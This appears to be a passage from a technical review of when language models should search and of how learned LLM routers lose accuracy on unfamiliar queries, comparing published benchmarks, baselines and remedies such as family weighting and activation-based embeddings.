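Even on MATH-500, the model's decisions don't beat the difficulty baseline that Pishehvar and colleagues recommend. The model searched on 14% of the easiest problems and 60% of the hardest. In total it searched on 194 problems, including 136 of the 279 it got wrong without the tool. The 194 problems that the dataset rates hardest would have included about 139 of those 279. On the hardest problems, the model got 21.6% right with the tool and 23.9% without.

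### Facts that changed after training

A model can be confident in an outdated answer because the answer was true when the model learned it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues couldn't test this case because their search engine used a copy of Wikipedia from 2020 or earlier, years before Llama 3.1 came out. Searching it could supply facts the model had forgotten, but no newer ones.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tests six open models on 1,342 Wikidata facts that change over time, such as who coaches a team, heads a government, chairs an organisation or owns a company. The questions cover different years, and the models' training data ends between September 2022 and June 2024. When asked who coaches the football club PSG in 2026, Llama-2 7B named Thomas Tuchel, who had held the job before its training ended. The right answer was Luis Enrique.

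Models were less sure of outdated answers than of right ones, but the difference was too small for a reliable trigger. Average entropy was 1.12 for right answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for people who had never held the post. With a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, a retrieval trigger would have skipped the search for 55% of the outdated answers, ranging from 37% to 72% across the models. Entropy still gives some warning, because models were more confident in only 31% of the outdated answers than in the median right answer, and this would be 50% if they were equally confident in both kinds.

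Elbadry and colleagues make a stronger claim, that any method based on uncertainty or correctness is unable by construction to detect changed facts. In their tests, such scores, including semantic entropy and several hidden-state probes, separated changed facts from unchanged ones with average AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.57. But a retrieval trigger needs to find wrong answers, and a model can be wrong about an unchanged fact too. The missed outdated answers are more relevant evidence for retrieval, and they show that the signal is weak but present.

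The researchers trained a probe specifically to recognise changed facts, and it reached 0.83 to 0.95. No activation can record an event that happened after training, so the probe must rely on something else. Their experiments suggest that it responds to how strongly several candidate names compete inside the model, which resembles the conflict signal that Dey and colleagues propose for the Chelsea question.

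Outdated knowledge also affects advice on questions that don't seem to be about current events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that based its health guidance on older, less protective medical thresholds, without any sign of uncertainty. A rule to search whenever a question concerns events after the model's training ended wouldn't catch such cases. The end date is also hard to establish. Some models in the same study had several partial cut-off dates, and some gave a date that was too early while inventing events from long after their training.

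### Search agents that search too much or too little

Researchers have found both needless and missing searches in agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Search Wisely* (2025) measures needless searches by stopping the agent just before each search and instructing it to answer that query from its own knowledge. The search counts as needless if this answer is equivalent to the one the agent gave after searching. Both answers can be wrong, so a needless search doesn't necessarily mean the agent knew the answer. A missing search is a step where the agent didn't search and got the step wrong.

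According to *SAAS* (2026), training that rewards only the final answer quickly makes searching the default, even when the model already has the knowledge. Agents also keep searching after they have found enough evidence. A fixed penalty for each search didn't reliably solve the problem, because what the model can do without searching changes during training.

The same kind of reward can also eliminate searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) followed one such searcher on 1,000 fixed questions.

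| Training step | Runs that produced an answer | Runs with no search | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.8% | 1.2% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 0.4% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 49.9% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 99.3% | 100% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 100% | 19.2% |

After training, the searcher made no searches in 20,000 test runs across seven datasets. At step 300, half of the runs ended without an answer, so skipping the search may have been an easy way to finish and earn some reward. In both cases, the agent learned whichever habit earned the most reward in its training environment, and that reward did not depend on whether its searches matched gaps in the model's knowledge.

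*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that runs with no search, with repeated queries or with invalid queries had lower accuracy than runs without these faults. Hard questions may cause both the faults and the wrong answers, so this doesn't show how much the faults themselves lowered accuracy.

A habit of always searching can carry over to new tasks better than a learned judgment about when to search. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters searched too little, averaging 1.72 searches per question. Training it to always search, using only questions from HotpotQA, raised the average to between 2.47 and 2.84. It then matched an 8-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA and did well on harder search tasks absent from its training, such as BrowseComp-Plus. When a tenth of the searches failed, the trained models lost about 2 points of accuracy, compared with about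 12 for the untrained one. Always searching is a sensible policy for a model that knows little, but it gives no evidence of self-knowledge, because the training removed the choice of whether to search.

On questions that have no answer, general-purpose models with a search tool tend instead to search too much. Xie and colleagues measured the tokens used per correct response, counting written tokens in full, read tokens at a quarter and each search as 500 tokens. When they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, this total almost tripled, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point, but correct refusals on unanswerable ones fell by 1.2 points, so more reasoning didn't help the model recognise when to stop.

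Longer tasks make such faults harder to detect. Lin and colleagues point out that most uncertainty measures were designed for single questions, whereas an agent's errors at one step affect the next. When they averaged an agent's confidence over all stages of a task, the result hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

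## How much do learned routers lose on unfamiliar queries?

In published results, learned routers lose from less than one to 37 percentage points on unfamiliar queries. Much of that variation comes from how different the new queries are and what the researchers compare the router with.

### Ways of measuring the loss

Many studies split each dataset at random, train the router on one part and test it on the other. The test queries then come from the same datasets as the training queries, so nothing about them is unfamiliar. Researchers have three stricter tests:

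- **A new benchmark.** The test dataset is absent from training, but a similar one may be present. HumanEval is new to a router trained on MBPP, although both ask for short Python functions.
- **A held-out family.** The researchers remove a whole subject or type of task from the training data, for example by training on science questions and testing on the humanities.
- **A new kind of work.** The test tasks ask for something else altogether, such as repairing a software project over many steps when the training tasks each needed a single answer.

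The choice of test can change whether a router appears to adapt to each query. In *False Floors* (2026), a study of routing for safety, the routing rule chose between models query by query when the data were split at random, but picked the same model for every query when a whole group of data was held out.

A fall in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar queries also mixes two causes, because the new queries may be harder for every model and the router may be choosing worse. Comparing the router with a baseline on both sets helps to separate them:

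*router's own loss = (router − baseline) on familiar queries − (router − baseline) on unfamiliar queries.*

Suppose a router's accuracy falls from 80% to 65% on unfamiliar queries, while one fixed model's falls from 76% to 70%. Harder queries account for 6 points of the router's 15-point drop. The other 9 are the router's own loss, which takes it from 4 points ahead of the fixed model to 5 behind. A cleaner way to measure this loss is to train two copies of the router, one with the new kind of query in its training data and one without, and test both on the same questions.

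### The baselines

The usual baseline, the best single model, sends every query to the model that did best on the training data. With two models, that is normally the larger one, but with a dozen, the largest may not be the best. If the router's purpose is to save money, it should also beat random escalation at equal cost. Picking a model at random from the whole pool is a much weaker baseline, because its expected accuracy is only the pool's average.

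Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared routers over 20 small models and 15 datasets. The test queries came from the same datasets as the training queries. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) sets out the average accuracies:

| Policy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random model | 48.79% |
| RouterDC | 61.33% |
| Best single model | 68.01% |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.94% |
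| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% |
| Oracle | 91.64% |

RouterDC, which learns to place each query near the models that answer it well, scores more than 12 points above random choice but almost 7 below a single model. The best router is only about 4 points ahead of the best single model, so a modest loss on unfamiliar queries would erase that lead. Li and colleagues chose the best single model after seeing all the results, which makes it slightly harder to beat than one chosen from training data.

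When cost was ignored, none of the routers that Torti and colleagues tested on unfamiliar queries beat the best single model. They point out that some of the apparent opportunities to beat it may have been due to luck, because they collected one response per model for each query. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) checked this with several responses per query and found that this randomness was not the main reason routers fall so far short of the oracle.

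### RouteLLM on exam questions and school mathematics

RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024) provided the early evidence by training routers on votes from Chatbot Arena and testing them on a choice between GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. The routers clearly beat random escalation on MT Bench, whose open-ended prompts resemble what Arena users write. But routers trained only on Arena votes did about as well as random escalation on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Ong and colleagues attribute this partly to the votes' sparse coverage of possible model pairs, which they say hurts routers with many parameters most.

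They then added two kinds of training data, and the results improved. The first was about 1,500 MMLU validation questions, labeled by checking both models' answers against the answer key. These equaled only about 2% of the roughly 65,000 Arena votes left after filtering. The second was about 120,000 chat queries, for which GPT-4 judged whether its own earlier response or Mixtral's was better. Collecting these labels cost about $700.

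MMLU test questions are no longer unfamiliar to a router trained on MMLU validation questions, so its improvement shows how easily a designer can cover a new domain once someone has identified it. The added chat queries don't come from either benchmark, so any gain from them is closer to real transfer.

The paper's abstract claims strong generalisation, but the evidence it mentions is the test with new pairs of models. A router that works with a new pair of models can still do no better than chance on a new kind of question.

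### BARP and three new tasks

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, ran a broader test. Their router, BARP, trains as a deployed system would, getting a result only from the model it called. For each training query it picks a model, receives a reward that combines the answer's score with its cost, and adjusts its choices. The user sets the weights on quality and cost, and can change them later without retraining. They compared BARP with RouterDC and GraphRouter, which need every model's result on every training query. GraphRouter represents queries, tasks and models as a network and predicts which model suits a query.

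All three routers were trained on GSM8K, MMLU, school science questions, Winogrande (pronoun puzzles), and Natural Questions. The new tasks were MBPP, HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a passage), and HotpotQA. The last column subtracts the always-largest policy's drop in performance from each router's drop, to account for the new tasks being harder.

| Policy | Five familiar tasks | Three new tasks | Fall | Router's own loss |
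|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 34.54% | 29.14% | 5.4 | |
| Always the largest model | 70.87% | 64.50% | 6.4 | |
| RouterDC | 63.68% | 44.55% | 19.1 | 12.8 |
| GraphRouter | 65.42% | 52.45% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| BARP | 73.57% | 66.08% | 7.5 | 1.1 |

About a third of RouterDC's drop and half of GraphRouter's therefore come from the new tasks being harder. On the tasks they were trained on, RouterDC already trailed the largest model by 7.2 points and GraphRouter by 5.5, and both gaps widened on the new tasks.

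Learned routers sometimes did worse than random choice on new tasks. On MBPP, choosing randomly among the 11 candidate models would score 51.6% on average, but RouterDC scored 39.1%. On HotpotQA, RouterDC and GraphRouter scored 25.0% and 22.2%, while always using the smallest model would have scored 27.5%. Both routers scored about 70% on HellaSwag, but GPT-4 alone scored 84.0%.

BARP transferred far better than the other two, but the evidence that it beats a single model is weak. Its lead over the largest model on new tasks is 1.6 points (the 2.45% that Wei and colleagues report is a relative figure), and HotpotQA supplies all of it:

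| Task | Largest model | BARP |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 68.62% | 68.24% |
| HellaSwag | 83.96% | 83.72% |
| HotpotQA | 40.93% | 46.29% |

On MBPP and HellaSwag, the largest model, GPT-4, was also the best of the 11. The next-best model on HellaSwag was almost 10 points behind, so the simplest explanation for BARP's score is that it sent nearly every query to GPT-4. That would be a sensible choice, but it doesn't require judging individual queries.

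HotpotQA uses a different pool of six open models, in which the largest isn't necessarily the best. Natural Questions, one of the training tasks, uses the same pool. BARP beat the largest model there by almost 14 points, which accounts for its whole average lead on the familiar tasks too. It may have learned from Natural Questions that another model in the pool is better at factual questions, and HotpotQA consists of factual questions. Comparing BARP with the best of the six models would settle this, but Wei and colleagues don't report each model's score.

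The result also looks different when cost is considered. Averaged over all eight tasks, a query cost $0.00005 with the smallest model, $0.00329 with the largest, $0.00094 with GraphRouter and $0.00047 with BARP. For the same cost as GraphRouter, a designer could send a random 27% of queries to the largest model and the rest to the smallest, and score about 42%. GraphRouter scored 60.6%, so it is a good router by this standard, and BARP is better, at 70.8%.

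However, this baseline is too easy to beat because it starts from the smallest model. That model averaged 39% on the four familiar tasks from the main pool, while Mixtral 8x7B, another open model in that pool, averaged 63%. Random escalation from Mixtral would probably be much harder to beat. The cost figures also combine familiar and new tasks, so they don't show how much any router saved on the new ones.

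### From single answers to agentic coding

Learned routers lose the most when they face a new kind of work. *Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeRouterBench, a set of about 10,000 coding tasks with results from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and cheaper models such as Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.5. Most of the tasks ask for a single answer, such as a function, a bug fix or a set of tests. The researchers used 7,080 tasks to develop routers and 2,919 to test them. They then gave the routers agentic tasks, in which a model has to navigate a software project, edit files and fix its own errors over as many as 40 steps.

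Four of the routers were simple classifiers that don't change after training. Two were RouteLLM designs that Zhou and colleagues retrained on the coding tasks. The other two predict the best model from the words in the task, one with logistic regression and the other with a small neural network. A fifth was a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters.

Their own system, ACRouter, keeps learning while it works:

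1. The fine-tuned Qwen model and a set of fixed rules vote on which model should do the task. They draw on a table of which model did best on each type of coding, and on the ten most similar tasks in memory.
2. The chosen model does the task.
3. A checker parses the code and runs it in an isolated environment, without access to the hidden tests, and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
4. The system stores the task, the model, the score and the cost in memory for later decisions.

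Zhou and colleagues designed it this way because they concluded that routers lack information more than reasoning ability. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose a model from short descriptions of the eight, the chosen models scored 41.4% on the single-answer tasks. With a table of past results by task type, the score rose to 47.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best coder in the pool but the worst of the eight at choosing models. With descriptions only, its choices scored 39.3%, barely above the 38.8% from random picks.

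The last column of the table below shows the score that random escalation would get for the same money. It assumes a mix of Opus and MiniMax-M2.7, the cheapest model on the agentic tasks (14.3% for $3.58). With this mix, each extra dollar adds half a percentage point to the score.

| Policy | Single-answer tasks | Agentic tasks | Cost of agentic tasks | Random escalation at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
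| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 46.2% | 8.9% | $9.50 | 17.3% |
| Neural network on words | 47.0% | 13.4% | $11.44 | 18.2% |
| Logistic regression on words | 47.3% | 19.6% | $16.79 | 20.9% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 47.2% | 21.4% | $16.48 | 20.7% |
| Random model | 38.8% | 31.3% | $36.76 | 30.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.4% | 55.4% | $74.81 | 49.9% |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8% | 57.1% | $89.28 | |
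| ACRouter | 50.0% | 62.5% | $52.97 | 39.0% |

The four classifiers scored 26 to 37 points lower on the agentic tasks than on the others. Task difficulty can't explain the drop, because Opus did better on the agentic tasks. The classifiers went from 2–3 points ahead of Opus to 36–48 points behind, a loss of 39 to 51 points relative to Opus.

The classifiers also scored well below random choice, but random choice cost at least twice as much because a quarter of its picks were Opus or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models on these tasks. At equal cost, logistic regression and the BERT router were about level with random escalation and the other two were clearly worse, so whatever skill the classifiers had on the single-answer tasks did not carry over.

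The matrix factorisation router almost certainly sent nearly every agentic task to Qwen3-Max, since it solved 8.9% of them for $9.50 and Qwen3-Max alone solved the same share for $9.58. In the single-answer data, Qwen3-Max was the best model in the pool at writing tests, scoring about 83%.

Part of the loss comes from larger gaps between the models rather than worse routing. On the single-answer tasks, the eight models' averages lay between 36% and 44%, so a bad choice usually lowered the score only slightly. On the agentic tasks, Opus scored 57.1%, Kimi-K2.5 18.8% and Qwen3.5-Plus 2.7%, so a router that made equally poor choices on both sets would lose far more there. *False Floors* separates these effects by writing the loss as how often the choice flips multiplied by the gap between the models. Holding out HELM, one of its benchmarks, raised both factors.

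Zhou and colleagues conclude that routers which don't learn during use generalise poorly, but the fine-tuned Qwen model scored within two points of Opus without learning during the test. Judging by its cost of $74.81, it sent most of the tasks to expensive models, which happened to be the right policy.

ACRouter received feedback on each agentic task before choosing a model for the next, so its score reflects learning during the test as well as transfer. Its 5.4-point lead over Opus is also small, equal to six tasks out of 112. Zhou and colleagues describe the agentic set as 176 tasks, but the percentages and cost-adjusted totals fit only 112. For example, Opus's 57.14% is 64 out of 112, but no whole number of tasks out of 176 gives that percentage.

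A stronger single model was also available. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 alone solved 75.0% of the agentic tasks for $41.04, more than ACRouter solved and at a lower cost. This figure comes from a later run than the other results, so the routers may not have had the same GPT-5.4 answers to choose from. A designer also couldn't easily have predicted it, because GPT-5.4 came second to Opus on the development tasks (41.2% against 42.9%). Still, it would have been the best choice for anyone willing to try each model on a few dozen agentic tasks first.

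### Smaller losses on similar tasks

Routers lose much less when the new queries resemble the old ones. *LLM Router* (2026) trained routers on 4,722 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested them on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. It compared them on those questions with copies trained on a full mixture of data, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison.

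| Router | Trained on science only | Trained on the full mixture | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor for each model | 86.53% | 86.93% | 0.4 |
| Neighbour voting | 85.36% | 85.78% | 0.4 |
| SharedTrunkNet, the paper's own router | 88.15% | 88.90% | 0.7 |
| One predictor for all models | 87.24% | 88.50% | 1.3 |
| Matrix factorisation | 81.87% | 85.98% | 4.1 |
| GraphRouter | 85.61% | 91.29% | 5.7 |

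GraphRouter was the best router with the full mixture and lost the most without it. The change in subject was mild, since every question still had the same exam's multiple-choice format, and the paper says its router isn't meant for radically different queries. The comparison copies also had more data because they used the full mixture, which may explain part of the difference.

*VL-RouterBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, also found a mild loss. It held out one dataset from each of three groups (general questions, science and charts), trained routers on the other 11, and tested them on the three held out. RouterDC's overall score, which the benchmark uses to rank routers, fell from 73.3 on familiar datasets to 68.9 on the held-out ones. The two scores come from different questions, so a difference in difficulty may have affected the size of the fall.

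The best evidence that routers transfer to unfamiliar queries comes from *ICL-Router* (2025). Wang, Li and colleagues trained routers on five benchmarks and tested them on five others, using eight open models of roughly equal size. ICL-Router describes each model by its successes and failures on 500 difficult questions, and a language model uses that record to predict whether the model will answer a new query correctly. This lets designers add a new model without retraining the router.

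| Policy | Five familiar benchmarks | Five new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 57.9% | 49.4% |
| Best single model | 69.1% | 59.8% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.7% | 63.0% |
| RouterDC | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| EmbedLLM | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| ICL-Router | 76.3% | 66.5% |
| Best model for each benchmark | 73.2% | 65.7% |

Every router and the best single model scored about 9 to 11 points lower on the new benchmarks, so the routers' leads over that model hardly changed. RouterDC's lead went from 3.2 points to 3.4, and ICL-Router's from 7.2 to 6.7. EmbedLLM's lead shrank the most, by about 2 points.

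However, each new benchmark resembled one used in training. AIME and OlympiadBench are both competition mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP are both short programming problems. Among the eight models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B was the best at mathematics and programming on the training benchmarks, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the best average. A rule that sends mathematics and programming to Nemotron and everything else to DeepSeek would score 63.7% on the new benchmarks, slightly more than three of the four learned routers. RouterDC and ICL-Router both scored exactly 58.00% on AIME, the same as Nemotron alone, so they probably sent all the AIME questions to Nemotron.

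RouterDC's results across these studies show that how it compares with a single model depends heavily on the pool of models. It scored 20 points below a single model on the new tasks of Wei and colleagues, where GPT-4 was the best model on both tasks from the main pool. It scored 3 points above a single model here, where different models led on different benchmarks.

### How a weak baseline hides a loss

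How well the routers transfer to the five new benchmarks of Wang and colleagues depends on the baseline. Every router beats random choice by at least 13 points and the best single model by 3 to 7 points. Only ICL-Router beats a baseline that uses the best model for each benchmark, and its lead is 0.8 points. That last baseline is demanding, because choosing the best model for a new benchmark requires its results in advance.

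*SWRouter* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) uses a weak baseline of this sort for multi-turn conversations. It divides the average score of the router's chosen answers by the average score of all the candidate models, which is what random choice would score, and treats a ratio above 1 as confirmation that the router selects models effectively. On the five new benchmarks in the table above, always using the best single model would give a ratio of 59.8 / 49.4 = 1.21 without any routing.

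SWRouter's headline gain of 2.68% on unfamiliar tasks is measured against yet another baseline, a different method of choosing which parts of the conversation to put in the prompt. Beating that baseline can show that SWRouter builds better prompts, but a router that had stopped distinguishing between queries could also beat it.

Wu and colleagues avoid the choice of baseline by reporting each router's AUROC separately for familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks.

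## Why do learned routers fail on unfamiliar queries?

Many routers judge a new query by the recorded queries closest to it. To find out why this stops working on unfamiliar queries, Torti and colleagues examined which recorded queries are closest to them. They used two benchmarks, each made up of smaller datasets they call families. RouterBench has seven families, including the MMLU exam, the GSM8K word problems and the MBPP programming tasks. SPROUT has six, with 43,887 queries and results from 13 models.

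A router's score at a given λ is the average quality of its answers, from 0 to 1, minus λ times their average cost in dollars, so only quality counts at λ = 0. Its overall score is the average over 13 values of λ between 0 and 500.

### Neighbours from the same dataset

The researchers turned each query into an embedding with GTE, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. On RouterBench, 95.5% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own family on average, compared with 29.6% of queries picked at random. On SPROUT the figures were 97.3% and 31.9%. Within MMLU, the embeddings also grouped queries by subject.

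Difficulty had much less influence on which queries were close together. Among RouterBench queries from the same family and subject, the ten nearest neighbours were only 4% closer in difficulty than random ones. On SPROUT they were 25% closer.

Neighbour voting on familiar queries is therefore close to a rule that identifies the dataset and uses the model with the best average on it. The table compares the two methods when the training data includes every family.

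| Policy | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| Best model for the query's family | 0.721 | 0.810 |
| Best model for the query's subject | 0.723 | 0.812 |
| Neighbour voting | 0.728 | 0.819 |
| Oracle | 0.903 | 0.961 |

The family rule treats all GSM8K problems alike, yet it gets about three-quarters of neighbour voting's gain over the best single model. On RouterBench, neighbour voting chose a different model from the subject rule on 29% of queries, but these choices added only 0.005 to the score. The family rule doesn't need labels, because a simple classifier identified a RouterBench query's family from its embedding 99.97% of the time.

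More complex routers seem to do little beyond neighbour voting. *The Routing Plateau* measured how well routers rank the candidate models for the same query. On RouterBench, neighbour voting scored 0.768 and 11 other routers scored between 0.762 and 0.772. On SPROUT, neighbour voting scored 0.805, slightly above all the others. The paper attributes these similar scores to a difficulty all the methods share, which is predicting from a fixed embedding whether a particular model will answer a particular query correctly.

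### When the dataset is missing

Torti and colleagues then removed one family at a time from the training data and tested the routers on the removed family. On average, a single remaining family supplied 78.4% of a query's neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT.

This would do no harm if the family that supplied the most neighbours were a good guide to which models do well. To check, the researchers predicted each model's score on the held-out queries using neighbours from one remaining family at a time, and noted which family best predicted the differences between models. On RouterBench, that family also supplied the most neighbours in 7 of 91 combinations of held-out family and λ, compared with about 15 expected by chance. On SPROUT, it did so in 21 of 78, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The combinations are not independent, because every value of λ uses the same few families,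 so neither count is clearly different from chance.

Predicting a model's quality from neighbours in the wrong family can be less accurate than using no neighbours. A predictor that ignores the query and gives each model its average quality over all the training data had a mean squared error of 0.190 on RouterBench and 0.192 on SPROUT. Predictions from the GTE neighbours had errors of 0.206 and 0.207.

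GSM8K is an example of the problem. Its questions require a worked solution, but GTE placed them mainly near MMLU questions, which are multiple-choice. MT Bench, whose prompts are open-ended, was the best predictor of the models' relative quality on GSM8K. Models tend to write long answers to word problems but can answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, so the MMLU results probably made the expensive models look cheaper than they would be on GSM8K. Torti and colleagues didn't measure answer length, but their tests of the cost predictions are consistent with this explanation.

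Neighbour voting beat the best single model by about 0.03 on familiar queries in both RouterBench and SPROUT, but it lost this lead on unfamiliar ones. It scored 0.6615 on held-out RouterBench families, against 0.6618 for the best single model, and 0.7529 against 0.7575 on SPROUT.

### Weighting whole families

The researchers' first remedy keeps the GTE embeddings but stops relying on the nearest family. They train a simple classifier to recognise which training family a query comes from. A query from an unseen family fits none of them, so the classifier's probabilities show how much it resembles each one. The router uses these probabilities as weights:

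*value(q, m) = Σ over f of p(f | q) × (R(f, m) − λ × C(f, m)).*

Here *p(f | q)* is the probability that query *q* belongs to family *f*, and *R(f, m)* and *C(f, m)* are model *m*'s average quality and cost on that family. The router picks the model with the highest value.

Suppose a router gives a new word problem a 0.5 probability of belonging to an exam family, 0.3 to coding and 0.2 to conversation. This table uses invented numbers to show the value of two models on each family after subtracting cost.

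| | Exam | Coding | Conversation | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | **0.565** |
| Large model | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.540 |

If all 100 nearest neighbours are exam questions, neighbour voting picks the large model, but the weighted rule picks the small one because the large model's long answers cost too much in the other two families.

With the same GTE embeddings, family weighting scored 0.7006 on held-out families in RouterBench, 0.039 higher than neighbour voting, and 0.7603 in SPROUT, 0.007 higher. It beat every router from earlier work tested with GTE on RouterBench, and all but one on SPROUT.

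The rule uses no information about a query except its resemblance to each family. On familiar RouterBench queries, it scored 0.7211, almost the same as the rule that uses the best model for each family (0.7212) and slightly worse than neighbour voting. Its advantage on unfamiliar queries comes from using dataset resemblance more cautiously.

### A different representation

The second remedy changes the embedding but keeps the routing rules. The researchers replaced GTE with the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at its 21st layer. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so the main difference is that GTE was trained to match similar texts and Qwen was trained to respond to instructions.

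| Routing rule, held-out families | RouterBench, GTE | RouterBench, Qwen | SPROUT, GTE | SPROUT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour voting | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Linear (ridge) regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Small neural network | 0.6755 | 0.6918 | 0.7564 | 0.7667 |
| Avengers-Pro, which groups queries into clusters | 0.6662 | 0.6581 | 0.7439 | 0.7714 |
| Family weighting | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |

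Almost every rule improved. The researchers had picked the 21st layer after looking at RouterBench results, which could have inflated its results there, but neighbour voting did better with every layer from the 15th to the 28th than with GTE. SharedTrunkNet, a more elaborate router using the same Qwen model, scored 0.6949 on RouterBench, below neighbour voting, and 0.7829 on SPROUT, above family weighting.

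Most of the average gain from neighbour voting comes from one family in each benchmark. On RouterBench, about 88% came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 0.4125 to 0.5723. On SPROUT, about 90% came from OpenHermes, a large set of varied instructions. The score didn't change on MMLU-Pro and fell by 0.035 on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. It rose clearly in 10 of the 13 families, but the published confidence intervals account only for which queries were chosen within those families, so they don't show how likely a new family is to benefit.

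Even with the new representation, no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar queries when cost was ignored (λ = 0). That model scored 0.792 on RouterBench and 0.845 on SPROUT, while neighbour voting with Qwen scored 0.785 and 0.824. Several other rules scored the same as the best single model on RouterBench, probably because they sent it every query. Routers therefore beat that model only in settings where they also had to save money.

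The baseline is also easier to beat in those settings than it looks, because it uses the best single model for each λ, chosen without seeing the held-out family. On RouterBench, this made no difference at λ = 0, but at λ = 75 the chosen model scored 0.496, compared with 0.649 when the choice used all seven families. Averaged over λ, a single model chosen using every family scores 0.699 on RouterBench and 0.787 on SPROUT. Neighbour voting with Qwen roughly matches the RouterBench score, and family weighting beats it by 0.016. No router in the study reaches the SPROUT score. This isn't a fair baseline, since a designer couldn't choose that model before seeing the new family, but it shows that a few results from the new family could help more than a better router.

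### What the new representation adds

Qwen's activations group queries by answer format, multiple-choice or free text, more consistently than GTE does. When the researchers held out a query's family, 76.4% of its GTE neighbours on RouterBench shared its format, compared with 99.9% of its Qwen neighbours. On SPROUT, the shares were 58.9% for GTE and 90.2% for Qwen. Queries in the same family nearly always have the same format, so GTE's weaker grouping by format does no harm on familiar queries.

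One test of this explanation restricted GTE to neighbours with the right format. Its score rose to 0.6974 on RouterBench, closing about 92% of the gap to Qwen, and to 0.7584 on SPROUT, closing only 27%. The restriction also changes which families supply the neighbours, so even the RouterBench result doesn't prove that format alone explains the gap.

They also swapped the two predictions that neighbour voting makes, one for quality and one for cost.

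| Quality prediction | Cost prediction | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | GTE | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Qwen | GTE | 0.6754 | 0.7709 |
| GTE | Qwen | 0.6965 | 0.7560 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

On RouterBench, better cost predictions alone produce about 90% of the gain. A router can learn to predict how much an answer will cost, which is useful, without learning what any model knows.

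On SPROUT, the gain does come from predicting quality. But most of the improvement in those predictions is in estimating how well the models do on a query as a group. The error in predicted quality fell by 22% overall, but by only 2.4% when the researchers subtracted the average over all the models, leaving only the differences between them. Only these differences matter to a router, because a query that is equally hard for every model gives no reason to prefer one. The small improvement was still enough to raise the score by 0.018.

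Nobody has yet identified which other query properties Qwen's activations capture on SPROUT, where format explains little. The loss on MuSR is also unexplained. The study's routing tests compared only one text-embedding model with one set of activations, so other pairs might give different results.

### Stored results and visible difficulty

Pishehvar and colleagues found a similar weakness without changing the dataset. To avoid sampling ten answers for every new question, they built a store of questions they had already tested. For each one, the small model answered ten times and the large model once, and the system saved the results with an embedding of the question. The system then predicts the outcome for a new question from the results of the closest stored questions, giving more weight to closer ones.

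Unlike the small model's own uncertainty, this store contains direct evidence about the large model. The researchers tested it on 60 arithmetic problems they generated and on 100 GSM8K problems. The GSM8K test used a separate store of 150 GSM8K problems. The table gives the AUROC for three predictions.

| Prediction | Arithmetic, stored results | Arithmetic, semantic entropy | GSM8K, stored results | GSM8K, semantic entropy |
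|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large model will be right | 0.908 | | 0.518 | |
| The small model will be wrong | 0.621 | 0.892 | 0.607 | 0.872 |
| Escalation will fix the answer | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.570 | 0.656 |

The store predicted the large model's success very well on arithmetic but no better than guessing on GSM8K. The GSM8K problems weren't unfamiliar, since the stored and test problems came from the same dataset in each case. The predictions failed there because an embedding of the question couldn't capture what separates the problems the model solves from those it doesn't.

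The researchers hid the difficulty of each stored problem and predicted it from the difficulty of its neighbours. On arithmetic, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.98. The number of digits and operations is visible in the question, so the nearest neighbours were sums of about the same difficulty, and the neighbours' vote measured how often the large model solved sums that hard. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.23. There the researchers measured difficulty by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which a question's wording doesn't reveal.

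They say they forecast the collapse from the arithmetic result before running GSM8K, but the only evidence for this is their own account. With only two datasets, they can't predict what would happen at a correlation of 0.6. They didn't keep the individual scores, so the AUROCs have no confidence intervals. With 100 questions, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.06, which is far too small to explain a drop from 0.908 to 0.518. The correlation of 0.23 is less certain, because the number of calculation lines is a crude measure of difficulty.

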